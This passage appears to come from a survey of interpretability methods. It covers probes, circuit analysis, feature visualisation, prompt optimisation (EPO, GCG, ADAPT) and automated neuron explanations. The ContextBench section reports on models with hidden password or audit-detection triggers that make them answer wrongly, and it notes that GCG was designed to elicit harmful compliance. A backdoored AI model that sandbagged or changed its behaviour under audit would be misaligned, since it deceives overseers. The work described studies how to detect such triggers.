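I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the activations. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(T) is one bit, and H(T | R) is zero if the activations determine whether the subject is singular or plural. The average log loss of a probe cannot fall below H(T | R). Subtracting the loss from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information, and a probe with lower loss gives a tighter bound. Pimentel and colleagues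 concluded that researchers should use the best probe they can train, however complex. This contradicted the usual advice to keep probes simple so that they do not learn the task themselves.

The same definition leads to an awkward theorem that if no two sentences produce the same activations, the representation R holds exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence S does. The network computes R from S alone, and the data-processing inequality states that processing cannot add information, so I(T; R) is at most I(T; S). If no two sentences produce the same activations, S can in principle be recovered from R, so by the same inequality I(T; S) is at most I(T; R). The two quantities are therefore equal.

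The assumption is mild because there are infinitely many possible vectors between any two, and even vectors drawn at random would almost never coincide. The proof ignores the limited precision with which computers store numbers. If the activations at "cabinet" after "The keys to the cabinet" differ from those after "The key to the cabinet" in a single distant decimal place, they contain complete information about the subject's number. Even an untrained network can satisfy the assumption. Pimentel and colleagues inferred that a perfect probe would teach researchers about the language but nothing about the representation. The theorem covers practically every network, so researchers can learn little about any one of them from the total amount of information.

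Their experiments showed that real probes are far from perfect. They compared a multilingual version of BERT, a language model from 2018, with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector whatever its context. In theory BERT's activations must hold at least as much information about a word's part of speech as the fixed vectors do, but the probes recovered more from BERT in only five of eleven languages, and in Turkish they recovered 4.2 per cent less. For grammatical relations between words, which depend more on context, the probes recovered more from BERT in every language, by at most about 12 per cent. The negative figures reflect the difficulty of learning to extract the information from a limited dataset, so they do not refute the theorem.

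This points to the natural reply, which Pimentel and colleagues themselves considered, that researchers care about how easily someone can extract the information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, had made that idea precise. Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computation an enemy could decrypt it, so it holds all the information in the original, but to a reader without that power it is useless. They fix a family V of predictors that the reader may use and define the usable information from X to Y as

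I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X),

where H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average log loss that any predictor in V achieves with access to X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest loss without it. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can increase the usable information, as decryption does. 

The increase is consistent with the data-processing inequality, because the computation makes existing information easier to use without adding any. *Data Checklist* (2024) gives the example of a model learning more easily from word vectors than from raw sequences of words.

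Suppose two activations a and b are each 0 or 1 at random, and the subject is plural exactly when they differ. Together they carry one bit of information about whether the subject is plural. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, does no better than chance, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. If the next layer computes a third activation that is 1 when a and b differ, a linear probe can identify plural subjects perfectly. The usable information has risen to one bit, although the total information is unchanged. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the same gap between total and usable information for any representation that encodes a property in a highly non-linear form.

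Usable information is also easier to measure than ordinary mutual information, which is hard to estimate for long vectors. Xu and colleagues proved that if the family V is not too complex, an estimate of usable information from N examples typically has an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. However, the amount measured depends on V, which the researcher must choose. The later layers of a language model are not linear, so a linear probe may read information that the model cannot use, or miss information that it can.

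In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) narrow the choice of probes by considering two models that give identical output scores on every input. If the final activations of both have the same length and vary in every direction, and the output layers lose none of that variation, then an invertible linear map plus a shift turns one model's final activations into the other's. They argue that a sensible family of probes should therefore give the same results on both models. If the probes must also form a linear space with a finite number of parameters, only polynomials up to some fixed degree qualify, and linear probes are the case of degree one. The toy case above needs degree two, since a + b − 2ab equals 1 exactly when a and b differ. The theorem does not determine the degree and applies only to the last layer. Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version for models whose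 outputs nearly agree, which is a more realistic condition.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead penalised the probe for its complexity. In their setup, Alice knows the activations and the labels, Bob knows only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they share a trained probe that gives a label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, so confident, correct predictions need few bits. But Bob does not have the trained probe at the start, so Alice needs extra bits to make up for that.

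In one version, the online code, Alice sends a small block of labels uncompressed, both of them train a probe on it, and Alice uses that probe to encode the next, larger block, repeating this until Bob has all the labels. Suppose there are 1,000 singular or plural labels. If a probe learns the property from the first 100 and then gives the right label a probability of 0.9, the first 100 labels take one bit each and the other 900 take about 0.152 bits each, for a total of about 237 bits. If the probe needs 500 labels, the total is about 576 bits. The final accuracy is the same in both cases, but the code is much longer when the property is harder to learn. The other version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights.

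Voita and Titov tested both accuracy and code length on ELMo, a language model that predates BERT. On its lowest layer, which represents words without context, a probe reached 93.7 per cent accuracy on real parts of speech. It reached 96.3 per cent on a control task that assigned each word a random tag, which a probe can solve only by memorising words. By accuracy, then, the layer seems to encode the random tags better. The variational code reversed this to the sensible order, with 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. Across ten probe designs, accuracy put the tasks in the wrong order for this layer eight times, and code length never did.

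Description length therefore reveals a difference that, by the theorem, total information cannot. Like accuracy, however, it does not show that the model uses the property.

### Circuits that fit equally well

Circuit analysis can include interventions, which visualisations and ordinary probes do not use. Interventions help only if researchers choose the right ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), which argues for statistical tests in the field, demonstrates this with a tiny network. The input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. The network therefore computes Y = X by two routes, either of which would be enough.

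There are four candidate circuits: A alone, B alone, both, and neither. The faithfulness test here sets every unit outside the circuit to 0. One can also force a unit to 1 and ask whether the circuit predicts the result. If the unit lies outside the circuit, the circuit predicts no change. The table gives the output for X = 0 and then for X = 1:

| | No intervention | A forced to 1 | B forced to 1 |
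|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Circuit with A alone | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Circuit with B alone | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Empty circuit | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Without interventions, three circuits match the network perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both units together. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves A alone and B alone. Swapping the two units would leave the network unchanged, so no criterion that treats them alike can distinguish between these two circuits. Forcing single units to 1 rules out both and leaves only the circuit with both units, which the preference for small circuits had excluded.

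Because the routes are redundant, ablating one unit at a time would make both look dispensable. Someone who thought the circuit contained only A would expect disabling A to switch off the behaviour, but the behaviour would continue.

The example proves that candidates can tie with perfect faithfulness scores, but not that such ties are common. Breaking the tie requires knowing which units to force. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that when at least one candidate is exactly right on every test, further tests can only reduce the number of perfect candidates. In a large network, though, a backup route may be active only in some contexts, and finding the interventions that expose it is an unsolved problem.

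In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for ties between explanations of networks trained in the ordinary way. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three units each and computed "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They counted two explanations as incompatible if they accounted for the same behaviour by the same standards but proposed different algorithms, or placed the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

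Méloux and colleagues first listed the circuits that computed XOR on their own and looked for ways to interpret the units in each as logic gates. Many circuits computed XOR without error, and a single circuit allowed several consistent interpretations. They then worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that behave like its intermediate variables. For example, an algorithm can compute XOR as "X₁ or X₂, but not both", with "X₁ or X₂" as an intermediate variable. On the input (0, 0), that variable is 0. Setting it to 1, its value on (1, 0), changes the algorithm's answer from 0 to 1. The network passes this test if patching in the matching units' activations from (1, 0) changes its output in the same way. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Two different algorithms had perfect scores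 on the XOR network, each in more than one part of it.

These networks were trained, so the results are better evidence about real networks than a hand-built example is. But the task, XOR, has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has few answers to get right. Verb agreement covers countless sentences and would rule out more candidates, but a language model also has vastly more candidates to begin with. Nobody can list them all, so we cannot tell from the experiment which effect is larger. Méloux and colleagues also question whether an explanation has to be unique. It might be enough for an explanation to predict behaviour or let people control it. That standard is reasonable if the predictions include the effects of interventions, because the tied circuits in the A-or-B network give different predictions for those.

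### Matching a network to any algorithm

Interchange tests become less informative as researchers gain more freedom in matching activations to variables. They can match a variable to a group of units or, as is common with language models, to a direction in activation space. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without any restriction. Their alignment map φ can be any reversible function that turns a layer's activations h into an equally long list φ(h), in which some entries stand for the algorithm's variables. To intervene, they compute φ(h), replace the entries for one variable with their values from another input, convert the list back with the inverse of φ, and let the network finish its run.

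Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on φ, any network can match any algorithm perfectly under fairly weak assumptions. Different inputs must produce different activations, which Pimentel's argument about probes also requires, and every possible output must be reachable from some set of activations in the layer. The formal definition also requires the network and the algorithm to give the same outputs for the inputs under study. The intuition is that φ can identify the input from its distinct activations and compute every variable of the algorithm. After a swap, the inverse of φ can pick activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm specifies, so researchers end up crediting the network with computation done by φ.

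Experiments confirmed that this happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". With flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues reached an interchange-intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on untrained language models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot do the task.

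The theorem covers ordinary networks but places no limit on the complexity of the map, so it does not show that alignments found with simple maps are meaningless. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests that the complexity of the map carries information about what the network has learned. Restricting the map φ to linear functions blocks the proof, but it amounts to assuming that the network encodes the relevant variables linearly, and Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some features are not linear. A strict limit on the map also does not guarantee a unique answer, since Méloux and colleagues found competing algorithms even when they matched variables to plain groups of units. Voita and Titov's code lengths penalise a probe's complexity, but Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh complexity against accuracy for alignment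 maps.

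## Synthesised inputs, in images and in text

The theorems on feature visualisation show that misleading pictures are possible, but not that ordinary training produces them. Geirhos and colleagues looked for the problem in a real network, the image classifier Inception-V1. They reasoned that a synthesised picture can explain how the network handles photographs only if the network processes both in a similar way. They used units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one known class, such as "cat", so there was no doubt about what it should detect.

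At each layer, Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations from pairs of inputs using Spearman's rank correlation. This is 1 if both inputs put the layer's activations in the same order from weakest to strongest, and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. They computed the average correlation between two photographs of the same class (s_same), between photographs of different classes (s_diff), and between a photograph and the synthesised picture for its class (s_vis). They then rescaled the last figure:

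score = (s_vis − s_diff) / (s_same − s_diff).

A score of 1 means the synthesised cat resembles a photograph of a cat as closely as another cat photograph does. A score of 0 means it resembles the cat photograph no more than a photograph of an aeroplane does. If the three correlations were 0.50, 0.20 and 0.26, for example, the score would be 0.2.

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network. It rose in the last third, which is unsurprising because the procedure adjusts the picture until it activates the class unit at the end of the network. Geirhos and colleagues add that similar activations in late layers may still result from different processing. They would accept differences in the earliest layers, which respond to simple patterns, but the scores were also low in layers that other researchers have linked to parts of objects.

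Geirhos and colleagues repeated the test with two other collections of photographs, one containing only objects from outside the network's classes, to check whether any unusual picture would fail it. In most layers, same-class pairs from these collections still resembled each other more than photographs resembled synthesised pictures. An ordinary change of dataset therefore does not explain the result. A much larger departure from normal images might, but the synthesised pictures would then still be a poor guide to how the network processes photographs.

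The experiment covered one network, one visualisation method and ten randomly chosen classes, with ten synthesised pictures for each. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. The experiment did not cover hidden units, whose function is usually unknown and which researchers have more need to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone can build a network whose visualisations do not reflect its behaviour on photographs. They advise researchers to use visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and to combine them with other evidence, such as dataset examples.

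### From pixels to words

Gradient ascent does not work directly on words because, unlike pixels, they cannot change in small steps. It can instead adjust the vectors into which a language model turns its tokens, since these vary continuously, but the search usually ends at vectors that do not correspond to any word.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Interpretable Textual Neuron Representations for NLP*, had this problem with a small recurrent network they had trained on image captions. Recurrent networks are an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. The vectors they optimised had an average cosine similarity of only 0.24 to the nearest real word, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. When they substituted those nearest words, the activations were lower than those they found by searching the captions.

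A method called the Gumbel softmax worked better. It fills each position with a weighted mixture of every word in the vocabulary, then gradually concentrates the weight on a single word. The five-word phrases it produced activated the chosen units more strongly than the best phrases in the captions. For the unit that scores "race" as the next word, the best caption phrase was "finish line at a horse", with an activation of 9.45. The synthesised phrase reached 13.32, though it was not readable English. It mixed words for horse riding with a misspelt "motorcycles", which suggests that the unit responds to both kinds of racing.

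Bäuerle and Wexler (2020), in *What does BERT dream of?*, applied the same method to BERT, a much more complex model, with erratic results. They started each search from one of the ten corpus sentences that most activated the unit, but often ended with a lower activation than at the start. In one case "hands" was the best word for a position, but the search had already given it a very low weight in the mixture and could not raise it again. Another unit responded strongly to "for" but only weakly to the words with the most similar vectors, and a gradient gives little help in finding such an isolated word.

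In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) optimised input vectors without requiring them to correspond to words. Across 924 units in BERT, these vectors produced an average activation of 42.5, compared with 1.3 for the best single word in the vocabulary. They concluded that single units do not encode words and that explaining units by words is unfaithful. The comparison only weakly supports this, because BERT never receives such vectors when it processes text. Baeumel and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors may be adversarial, meaning that they exploit quirks of the network far from any normal input.

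They also optimised vectors for groups of units. For each of 100 words, they found the 250 units that responded most strongly to it, relative to each unit's maximum, and searched for a vector that activated the whole group. In 67 per cent of cases, the word nearest to the resulting vector was the original word. Choosing the units by their response to that word made the task easier, but the result shows that gradient ascent can recover a word when it optimises for enough units that respond strongly to it.

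### Evolutionary Prompt Optimization

Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, searched over real tokens instead of vectors or mixtures. They extended Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a technique for finding strings that make a language model comply with harmful requests, and named the result Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO). GCG tends to produce gibberish, so they added a penalty for it. For a text t, EPO tries to maximise

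L(t) = f(t) − λC(t),

where f(t) is the activation of the chosen unit and C(t) is the cross-entropy of the text. To compute C, one takes the probability p that a language model gives each token after the preceding ones, and averages −log p over the text. Fluent text has a low C, and λ sets how heavily the search penalises a high one.

No single value of λ suits every unit, so EPO uses several at once. In the experiments on Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters, the search ran as follows:

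1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens each, and eight values of λ between 0.1 and 10.
2. For each text, compute the gradient of L with respect to the choice of token at every position. This gives a rough estimate of how much each possible replacement would raise L.
3. Shortlist the 512 most promising tokens for each position. Make 32 copies of each text, and in each copy replace one token with a shortlisted one.
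4. Run the model on all 256 copies to get their true scores, and keep the best copy for each value of λ.
5. Repeat this 300 times. Every 30 rounds, discard all the texts but one, which helps the search to escape from dead ends.

The user receives a range of texts, from fluent ones with moderate activations to garbled ones with high activations. In the Pile, Pythia's training text, 12-token passages have an average C of 3.7, which means the model gives a typical token a probability of about 1 in 40. Thompson and colleagues treat any C below 6, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 400, as normal.

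Their main example is a unit in layer 10 that responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". Three of the texts that EPO produced for it show the trade-off:

| Synthesised text | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | 10.13 | 7.68 |

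Thompson and colleagues compared such synthesised texts with the 64 top-activating examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, the unit's activation was 1 to 1.5 higher on the synthesised texts. These texts also revealed triggers that a corpus search would rarely find, such as the misspelling "exmaple" and strings of several phrases that each mean "for example". An EPO search took about 200 seconds on one graphics processor, so the method takes little compute for a handful of units, but one pass through a corpus can find examples for thousands of units at once.

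The results depended heavily on the random starting point. In 60 runs on this unit, the highest activation reached in each run ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. A run that reaches only a low activation is therefore poor evidence that no text would activate the unit strongly.

### ContextBench and ADAPT

Later work tested EPO on many more targets, mostly SAE features. *ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) contains 715 tasks, including 205 features from SAEs for two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its detailed SAE results cover 102 features from Gemma.

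They compared EPO with GCG, with top-activating examples, and with texts that GPT-4o wrote from those examples and a description of the feature. They also introduced two variants of EPO. One periodically prompts GPT-4o for new texts based on the current ones. The other, EPO-Inpainting, keeps the tokens that contribute most to the activation and has a second model rewrite most of the rest.

Graham and colleagues counted only texts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. Within that range, EPO and its variants beat the top-activating examples on 95 to 97 per cent of features, GCG did so on 69 per cent, and GPT-4o on 17 per cent. EPO-Inpainting beat standard EPO on 60 per cent of features and lost on 37 per cent. The limit of 9 is generous, since at that level a typical token has a probability of about 1 in 8,000. The range extends well beyond what Thompson and colleagues considered normal for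 Pythia, although Graham and colleagues say it matches human writing. The win rates are more trustworthy than the average activations. Graham and colleagues divided each activation by the highest one among the feature's corpus examples, so no corpus example should score above 1, but one scored 35.

Other tasks in ContextBench used the model's output as the target. In one set, a method had to rewrite a sentence in a short story so that a particular word became a more likely ending. EPO often took shortcuts. In 8 of 20 stories Graham and colleagues inspected, it inserted the target word itself. In another story the target was "rash", in the sense of hasty, and EPO made the word more likely by mentioning shingles and fever.

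The hardest tasks involved models with a hidden trigger. Some of these models gave wrong answers to science questions whenever a password appeared in the prompt. Given only the unwanted behaviour, EPO recovered a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of attempts and GCG in 2.5 per cent. Neither ever recovered a password of two or three tokens, probably because changing one token at a time brings no reward until the whole password is in place. EPO never succeeded on a model whose trigger was any sign that someone was auditing it.

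Graham and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect the audit trigger and used the probe's direction as EPO's target. The resulting texts made the model give wrong answers in nearly 100 per cent of cases. But training the probe required examples of the trigger, which an investigator looking for an unknown trigger would not have. The experiment suggests that the choice of target can matter more than the search method.

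*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) concentrates on the search itself. Its method, also called ADAPT, first builds promising texts by repeatedly adding tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then improves them with some replacements guided by gradients, as in GCG, and others drawn from the model's predictions. It also keeps several groups of texts separate so that the search does not settle too early on variations of one text.

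Cardoso and colleagues tested ADAPT on 486 SAE features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. It produced a higher activation than GCG on 70.4 per cent of features, EPO on 78.6 per cent, and BEAST, a search that uses no gradients, on 84.0 per cent. ADAPT could beat these methods on a feature without finding the pattern that the feature responds to.

In this comparison GCG beat EPO on 63 per cent of features, whereas in ContextBench EPO beat GCG on 92 per cent. The results probably differ because Cardoso and colleagues ignored fluency when they scored the texts, gave GCG six independent attempts per feature, and ran EPO for 50 rounds, compared with 300 in the original experiments.

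Three raters, one of them an author, scored how easily they could make sense of the texts for 60 features, from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the top-activating examples). ADAPT's texts scored higher than GCG's, and GCG texts with stronger activation tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.645). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG made no clear difference to the ratings, so readable grammar may matter less than Thompson and colleagues assumed. But the raters saw each feature's explanation and top-activating examples beside the texts, so the ratings measure agreement with what the examples already showed, not how much someone would learn from a synthesised text alone.

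### Synthesised text and ordinary use

A successful search finds a text that strongly activates a feature, which is enough to refute a description that is too narrow. In ContextBench, the top-activating examples for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but EPO got stronger activations with famous people from the past. The published description of another feature misled GPT-4o, while texts from EPO showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1". Both cases fit the advice to use synthesised inputs for exploration.

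The same text is much less informative about how a unit behaves most of the time. Thompson and colleagues found that activations above 5 in their "for example" unit almost always came from phrases of that kind, but many unrelated texts produced activations up to 5. The synthesised texts show only what produces the unit's highest activations, and Thompson and colleagues warn that such texts can mislead when they are not typical of how a unit works.

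Strong activation is not evidence that the target means anything. Thompson and colleagues also ran EPO on random directions in Pythia's residual stream, 50 at each of seven layers. With no limit on cross-entropy, EPO found texts that matched these directions more closely than anything in 100 million tokens of the Pile, but the corpus examples matched slightly better when cross-entropy was held below 6. We have no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a feature, so evidence that a target has a meaning must come from a consistent pattern across many texts.

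ContextBench and ADAPT also do not test whether synthesised text activates a unit by the same route through the model as ordinary text. A layer-by-layer comparison in Inception-V1 showed that synthesised pictures did not follow the same route as ordinary ones, and researchers could make the same comparison in a language model. Thompson and colleagues propose a related step, searching for texts that activate the same unit through different earlier components.

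Suppose EPO produced "keys mice children" for a unit in a model that handles verb agreement. We would know that a string of plural nouns activates the unit strongly. To learn whether the unit is active at "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet", we would have to measure it on ordinary sentences. To learn whether the model uses it to choose "are", we would have to intervene on the unit.

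## Whether a description of a unit predicts its activity

A description such as "this unit responds to plural nouns" is much broader than a synthesised text because it implies a prediction for every text, including those that nobody looked at while writing it. To test such predictions, researchers give the explanation to a person or a second model and ask them to guess the unit's activations without seeing them. Earlier tests used image classifiers and sets of pictures, and later ones used written descriptions of units in language models.

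### Tests with people and image classifiers

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested units from many layers of Inception-V1. Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it very little. They then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly, so a guess would be right half the time. Ten participants chose correctly in 82 per cent of trials when the examples were synthesised. When the examples were ordinary photographs, they chose correctly in 92 per cent and answered almost four seconds faster. With no examples, they were close to chance.

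Borowski and colleagues included the photographs only as a baseline and did not expect them to be more helpful than the visualisations. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who scored 91 per cent with photographs and 72 per cent with visualisations. People with experience of image networks did no better than lay people. Units that researchers picked for their clear visualisations were not significantly easier than random ones, though an experiment with ten participants could miss a modest difference.

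Photographs may have an unfair advantage when the test pictures are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply, reasonably, that people want to know how a network handles natural images. However, their test pictures came from the extremes of each unit's activation range, so the accuracies of 82 and 92 per cent are closer to upper limits than to typical values.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested whether synthesised pictures help people distinguish what activates a unit from what usually appears with it, such as a dog's eyes from the rest of its face. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced it least. Participants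 had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who has learned from the examples that the unit responds to eyes should pick the copy with the eyes visible.

They recruited 323 people online and analysed the answers of 50 in each of five groups. Chance was again 50 per cent. People who saw no examples reached 60 per cent, probably because they could guess that a unit responds to whatever stands out in a photograph. Always picking the copy that leaves the main object visible gave 63 per cent. Synthesised examples raised accuracy to 67 per cent, but photographs and mixtures of the two did about as well, so the test did not show the supposed advantage over photographs that it was meant to detect. Because the square had a fixed size and shape, it could not isolate small details, and the test may have missed some of the precision of synthesised pictures.

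Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found that none of the nine image models they tested was easier to interpret than Inception-V1, the oldest. Larger networks might have been easier to explain because they have more units to spare for separate features. The study repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units, with more than 1,900 participants. The models had between 7 and 89 million parameters and were trained on between 1 million and 400 million images. With natural examples, participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for all nine models, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Synthesised examples helped less in every model.

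Researchers developed the visualisation recipe mainly on Inception-V1, so the comparison of synthesised pictures may favour that model, but the result for photographs does not have this problem. A more serious problem is that accuracy fell sharply from 80 per cent when Zimmermann and colleagues chose test photographs with less extreme activations. People had learned from the examples to recognise the two ends of a unit's range, but much less about the values between them. All nine models are also tiny beside current language models, so the study cannot show how scale affects units in language models.

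### A unit with a different meaning in each dataset

Researchers usually describe a unit in a language model by reading the examples that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that the description can depend heavily on where the examples come from. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through BERT and ranked them by how strongly they activated individual units. Their units were entries in the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of each sentence, whereas most later studies describe the hidden units of the MLPs.

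Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated unit 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. In novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase. A reader could have confidently described the unit from any one of these collections, but that description would have failed on the others.

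Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained a unit's top-activating sentences or randomly drawn ones. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 top-activating sets, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. A unit had on average 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the same space gave patterns as often as units did, so a clear pattern is not in itself evidence that a unit has a meaning.

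Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar vectors, and each collection occupies its own region of the space. The sentences that lie furthest in a given direction within one region are therefore likely to be close together, so they tend to share a topic, which may have little to do with the direction.

Some units did track a property more generally. In about a quarter of unit-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent within one collection as the unit's activation rose. About 6 per cent of pairs showed the same trend in both the novels and one set of Wikipedia passages, roughly double the share expected if the two collections were unrelated. But most trends did not carry over, so a description needs testing on a kind of text that did not supply its examples.

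### Descriptions that a language model writes and scores

Reading examples by hand is also slow. GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 hidden MLP units each, or 307,200 in total. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) used a stronger model, GPT-4, to both write and test the descriptions. In the first step, as described in *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), an explainer model receives passages with the unit's activation at each token and writes a short explanation of what activates the unit. A simulator then receives the explanation and other passages, without the activations, and estimates the activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the estimated and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion.

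An explanation can be partly wrong even when the simulated and real activations are highly correlated. Suppose the explanation is "plural nouns" and the text is "The keys to the cabinet are". The simulator might estimate 10 for "keys" and 0 for the other five words. If the unit's real activations are 4 for "keys", 2 for "cabinet" and 0 elsewhere, the correlation is 0.88, although the explanation fails to predict the activation on "cabinet".

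OpenAI released an explanation and a score for every neuron in GPT-2. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), only a little over a thousand explanations, about a third of one per cent, had a correlation of at least 0.8. OpenAI's announcement, which AI Singapore (2024) republished, acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that GPT-4 explained neurons less well than people did. Scores improved when GPT-4 thought up possible counterexamples and revised its explanations based on how the neurons responded to them, and when a more capable model wrote the explanations.

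A score may be low because the explainer missed the pattern, the simulator applied a good explanation badly, or the unit has no short description. *NeuronScope* (2026) attributes low scores partly to the use of a single description, which for a polysemantic unit tends to become a vague generalisation that fits none of its patterns well.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, asked whether explanations with good scores were accurate. They read an explanation as a claim that the unit activates on all texts that refer to a concept and on no others. If the explanation is "plural nouns", it produces a false positive when the unit stays inactive on "mice" and misses a case when the unit activates on "cabinet". They also read each explanation as a causal claim that the model uses the unit to carry the concept to later layers, so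 changing the unit's activation should change what the model does with the concept.

Even the highest-confidence explanations that GPT-4 wrote for units in GPT-2 XL had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The errors count directly against the explanations, while the causal result is less damaging because other units may carry the same information. Huang and colleagues questioned whether ordinary language is a good medium for such explanations, and whether single units are the right thing to explain. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found a similar problem in AlexNet, an early image classifier. Explanations of its single units were less complete and harder for people to understand than explanations of principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

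### The 2026 case for readable units

Results like these helped turn researchers from single units to SAEs. In late 2026, two groups argued that the field had given up on units too early. One group works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in the answer.

Nick Cammarata, who had started the GPT-4 project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire, opened the argument in October with the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata writes that the earlier project found about 1.7 per cent of units interpretable by its most generous measure. Based on what Cammarata calls preliminary audits, the essay's estimate for Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, is that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. A pole is the positive or negative side of a unit's activation, and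 the two sides may do different things. The two projects studied different models and used different measures, so the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent does not measure progress.

The essay makes a similar claim for image models. Cammarata reports that almost no units in the last layer of Inception-V1 were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100 per cent were after changes to the network's design that did not make it larger. This is hard to reconcile with the nine models that people found no easier to interpret than the original, although that study sampled units from many layers. Running the two-photograph test on the redesigned networks would show whether outside participants share Cammarata's impression.

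In November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reported prediction tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer's MLP in such a model consists of many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Tigges and colleagues first set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations to zero on each run, which raised the model's loss (its average cross-entropy on text) by 2.9 per cent. If the loss had been 2, for example, it would have risen to about 2.06, and a typical next token would have lost about 6 per cent of its probability.

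They then traced which earlier units drive each unit and which later units use its output, and grouped the cases into "modes", each with its own role. Most units had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Finally, AI agents ran experiments on the units and wrote descriptions, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

- A judge model used the description to predict whether a unit would activate in a passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the comparison was with random text.
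- A simulator estimated the unit's activation token by token where it was strong. Tigges and colleagues ablated the unit, put the simulated values in its place, and recovered 73 per cent of the restorable damage to the model.
- A model used the description to write text that activated the unit more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens.

The second test improves on correlation because the simulated activations have to be good enough for the rest of the model to use. This partly meets Huang's demand for causal evidence. However, the percentage is a share of the most that the procedure could restore, not of everything lost through ablation. If ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the procedure could undo at most 8 of them, a result of 73 per cent would mean undoing about 5.8.

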